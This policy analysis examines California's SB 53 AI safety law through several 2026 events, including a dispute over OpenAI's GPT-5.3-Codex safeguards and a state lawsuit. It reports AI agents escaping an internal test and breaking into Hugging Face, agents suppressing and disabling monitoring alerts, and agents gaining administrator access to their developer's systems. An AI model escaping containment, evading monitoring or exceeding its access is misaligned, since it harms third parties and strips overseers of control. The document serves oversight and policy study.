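SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its promises. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A score for completeness could miss a weakened promise. A developer that promises to stop training at a certain danger point and one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" have both covered how they respond to a dangerous model. A useful review would also assess how firm each promise is and whether the developer keeps it.

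### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If the group was right, OpenAI had probably broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

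OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". The safety report it published with the model says the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

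The two readings differ only for a high-risk model without long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. So OpenAI needs to be right about both the wording and its classification of the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI could probably have avoided this part of the dispute by formally amending its framework. On a literal reading of the 30-day rule, it could even have amended the framework, released the model and published the amended framework afterwards.

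OpenAI assessed the model itself using indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Indirect tests can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that a model has long-range autonomy. The tests detect it in 70% of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

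(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23

A cautious framework would require the safeguards unless the developer had ruled out long-range autonomy. OpenAI's approach was closer to requiring them only once it had evidence of that autonomy. SB 53 allows either rule, but readers need to know which one the developer has chosen.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The group could make its case from published documents because OpenAI had disclosed its framework, the model's risk category and its reasons for omitting the safeguards. A job applicant in New York City can't build such a case against an employer that has posted nothing. But OpenAI partly defended itself by citing the ambiguity of its own rule, which shows how vague wording can protect a developer.

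The status of the allegation is unclear. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### An incident outside the reporting duty

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho (2026) reported on this gap in California's law for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

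KQED gives two reasons. California's law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Three of the four types of critical safety incident require harm to have occurred, and for those the first reason is convincing. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody reported a death or injury. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. That is serious for the platform and its customers, but there is no sign that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold.

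The second reason is more debatable. The fourth type of incident, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, doesn't require harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive it. KQED notes that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment. If the exclusion is read narrowly, the incident could have been reportable, provided the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under a broad reading, a developer could treat almost anything that happens during a safety test as exempt.

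A later disclosure raises the same issue outside a test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI said agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for tests wouldn't apply to agents doing ordinary work, but OpenAI would still have had to judge whether their behaviour met the rest of the definition. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 keeps those reports confidential.

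European law might not have required a report of the July break-in either. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under the Act's definition of a serious incident, and "property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, which the agents didn't damage. The European Commission has tried to work around these limits in its guidelines. Signatories to the voluntary EU code have a separate duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

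### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It later published a fuller report, and outside investigators published theirs. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, so some government bodies knew even without a reporting duty.

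The public might have learned much less if the victim had been a small company without a security team. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches they suffer, but KQED notes that no comparable duty applied to the company whose AI carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive called for such a duty on 3 August.

OpenAI apparently didn't disclose the incident at first because it didn't know about it. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report. It may then look safer than a competitor that monitors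 carefully, much as an employer that never audits its hiring tool has no bad ratio to publish.

Also on 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to Altman. Their letter, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), made three requests:

- Preserve records of the break-in, any earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, and any staff concerns about the safeguards for testing.
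- Ensure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activity.
- Stop internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks, until OpenAI can show that it conducts them in a controlled way.

The letter cited state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy, not a frontier AI law. It asked OpenAI to keep the records but did not ask it to publish them. The third request could also weaken disclosure, because developers use these evaluations to find out whether a model belongs in a high-risk category. A long halt would leave their safety reports with less evidence. The risk to third parties could still justify a pause, but safer testing would be a better permanent solution than no testing.

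### What the known incidents can show

Other organisations soon disclosed incidents too. LawAI reported that by 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. A month earlier, KQED had found such disclosures only from OpenAI and Anthropic. It warned that companies that had disclosed nothing, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, might still have had similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one within days.

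The burst of announcements can't show whether such incidents were becoming more common. Companies may have started looking harder, or found it easier to admit a failure once OpenAI had done so. The announcements also can't show how often developers stay silent. A company that announces one incident in a year may have had two incidents or 50.

Xinhua reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when its agents got out of its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If so, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of these incidents. The share could be lower, because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about, and the count would omit any incidents OpenAI never noticed. If there were actually 160 incidents, for example, the share would be 17%.

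The 80 incidents don't establish a rate of non-compliance with SB 53. They may range from trivial to serious, and perhaps none met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody outside the state and the company can calculate how many reportable incidents went unreported, because that would require both a list of qualifying incidents and the confidential reports. The known cases are better evidence about the law's design than about compliance. The Hugging Face break-in alone shows that an AI system can attack another company without clearly triggering California's reporting duty.

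The 27 public disclosures are also evidence that companies sometimes reveal damaging information without a legal duty. OpenAI may have expected the incidents to come out anyway, wanted to warn others, or chosen to disclose the less embarrassing ones. Comparing the 27 with the rest would help distinguish these explanations, but it would require the details that the state says OpenAI has withheld.

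### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor unreleased models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

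OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident would cover the attack on Hugging Face but leave out some other events. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. If the agents exposed nobody else's information, this wouldn't count as a serious incident under the definition, even though a model that can take over its developer's systems may be harder to control later. The proposed security requirements might help prevent such an event, but the public wouldn't necessarily learn about it if it happened.

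Monitoring and disclosure are also different duties. A developer could monitor its models, find an incident and report it only to the Office of Emergency Services. Unless legislators also changed the confidentiality rules, the public would see only the anonymised totals that the office must publish from 2027.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents the objection that the changes would help OpenAI by burdening its competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in systems for controlling AI, argued that extra staff, technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 while trying to limit state regulation. It wrote to Governor Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

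The strength of this objection depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If monitoring cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.15% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion but 5% for one that earns $600 million. A developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold would therefore bear a much heavier burden than OpenAI, relative to its revenue. But the small start-ups that Kimura and OpenAI describe would be exempt if the duties applied only above that threshold. Kimura also accepted that stronger protections may be necessary as models improve, even if they benefit OpenAI.

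Exempting smaller frontier developers would leave a different problem, because a model can break into someone else's systems regardless of its developer's revenue. Legislators could scale the monitoring to the abilities of the model being tested, so that a small company would face the full cost only if it was developing a model capable of a serious attack.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. But he doubted OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53. According to The Next Web, the company supported the law only after Newsom had signed it. The article also quotes Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who suggested more cynically that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

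Whether the amendment is a good idea doesn't depend on these motives. OpenAI's conduct that month gives some support to both views. It said that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyber risk, and it paused some internal work until it could strengthen security. If OpenAI described the pause accurately, its framework affected development, but with the announcement OpenAI also told customers and investors that its next model was extremely capable.

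The legislature apparently didn't adopt OpenAI's proposal in 2026. OpenAI made the request in the final days of the session, and neither Newsom's office nor Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, responded to Politico's questions about it. In July, Wiener had told KQED that the law was still strong. By September, according to Pho, Wiener considered its failure to cover the break-in a mistake. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had yet to secure.

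### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) said the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

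The suit doesn't appear to be a direct enforcement action under SB 53. The complaint's heading instead cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions SB 53 in describing the claims.

A court could still consider SB 53 without the state suing for a penalty under it, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and so often lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 forbids the first if the statements concern catastrophic risk, and the second if the policies are part of the company's framework.

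The older laws cited in the complaint have advantages for the state. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for testing models safely. The older laws let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly.

The fines are harder to compare because the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer instead, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

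OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state still has to prove its allegations, but the figure of more than 80 incidents suggests that the investigation obtained information that OpenAI's public reports had left out.

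That figure emerged only after a major attack, a victim going public and a formal investigation. California can't count on the same sequence for every developer. Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.
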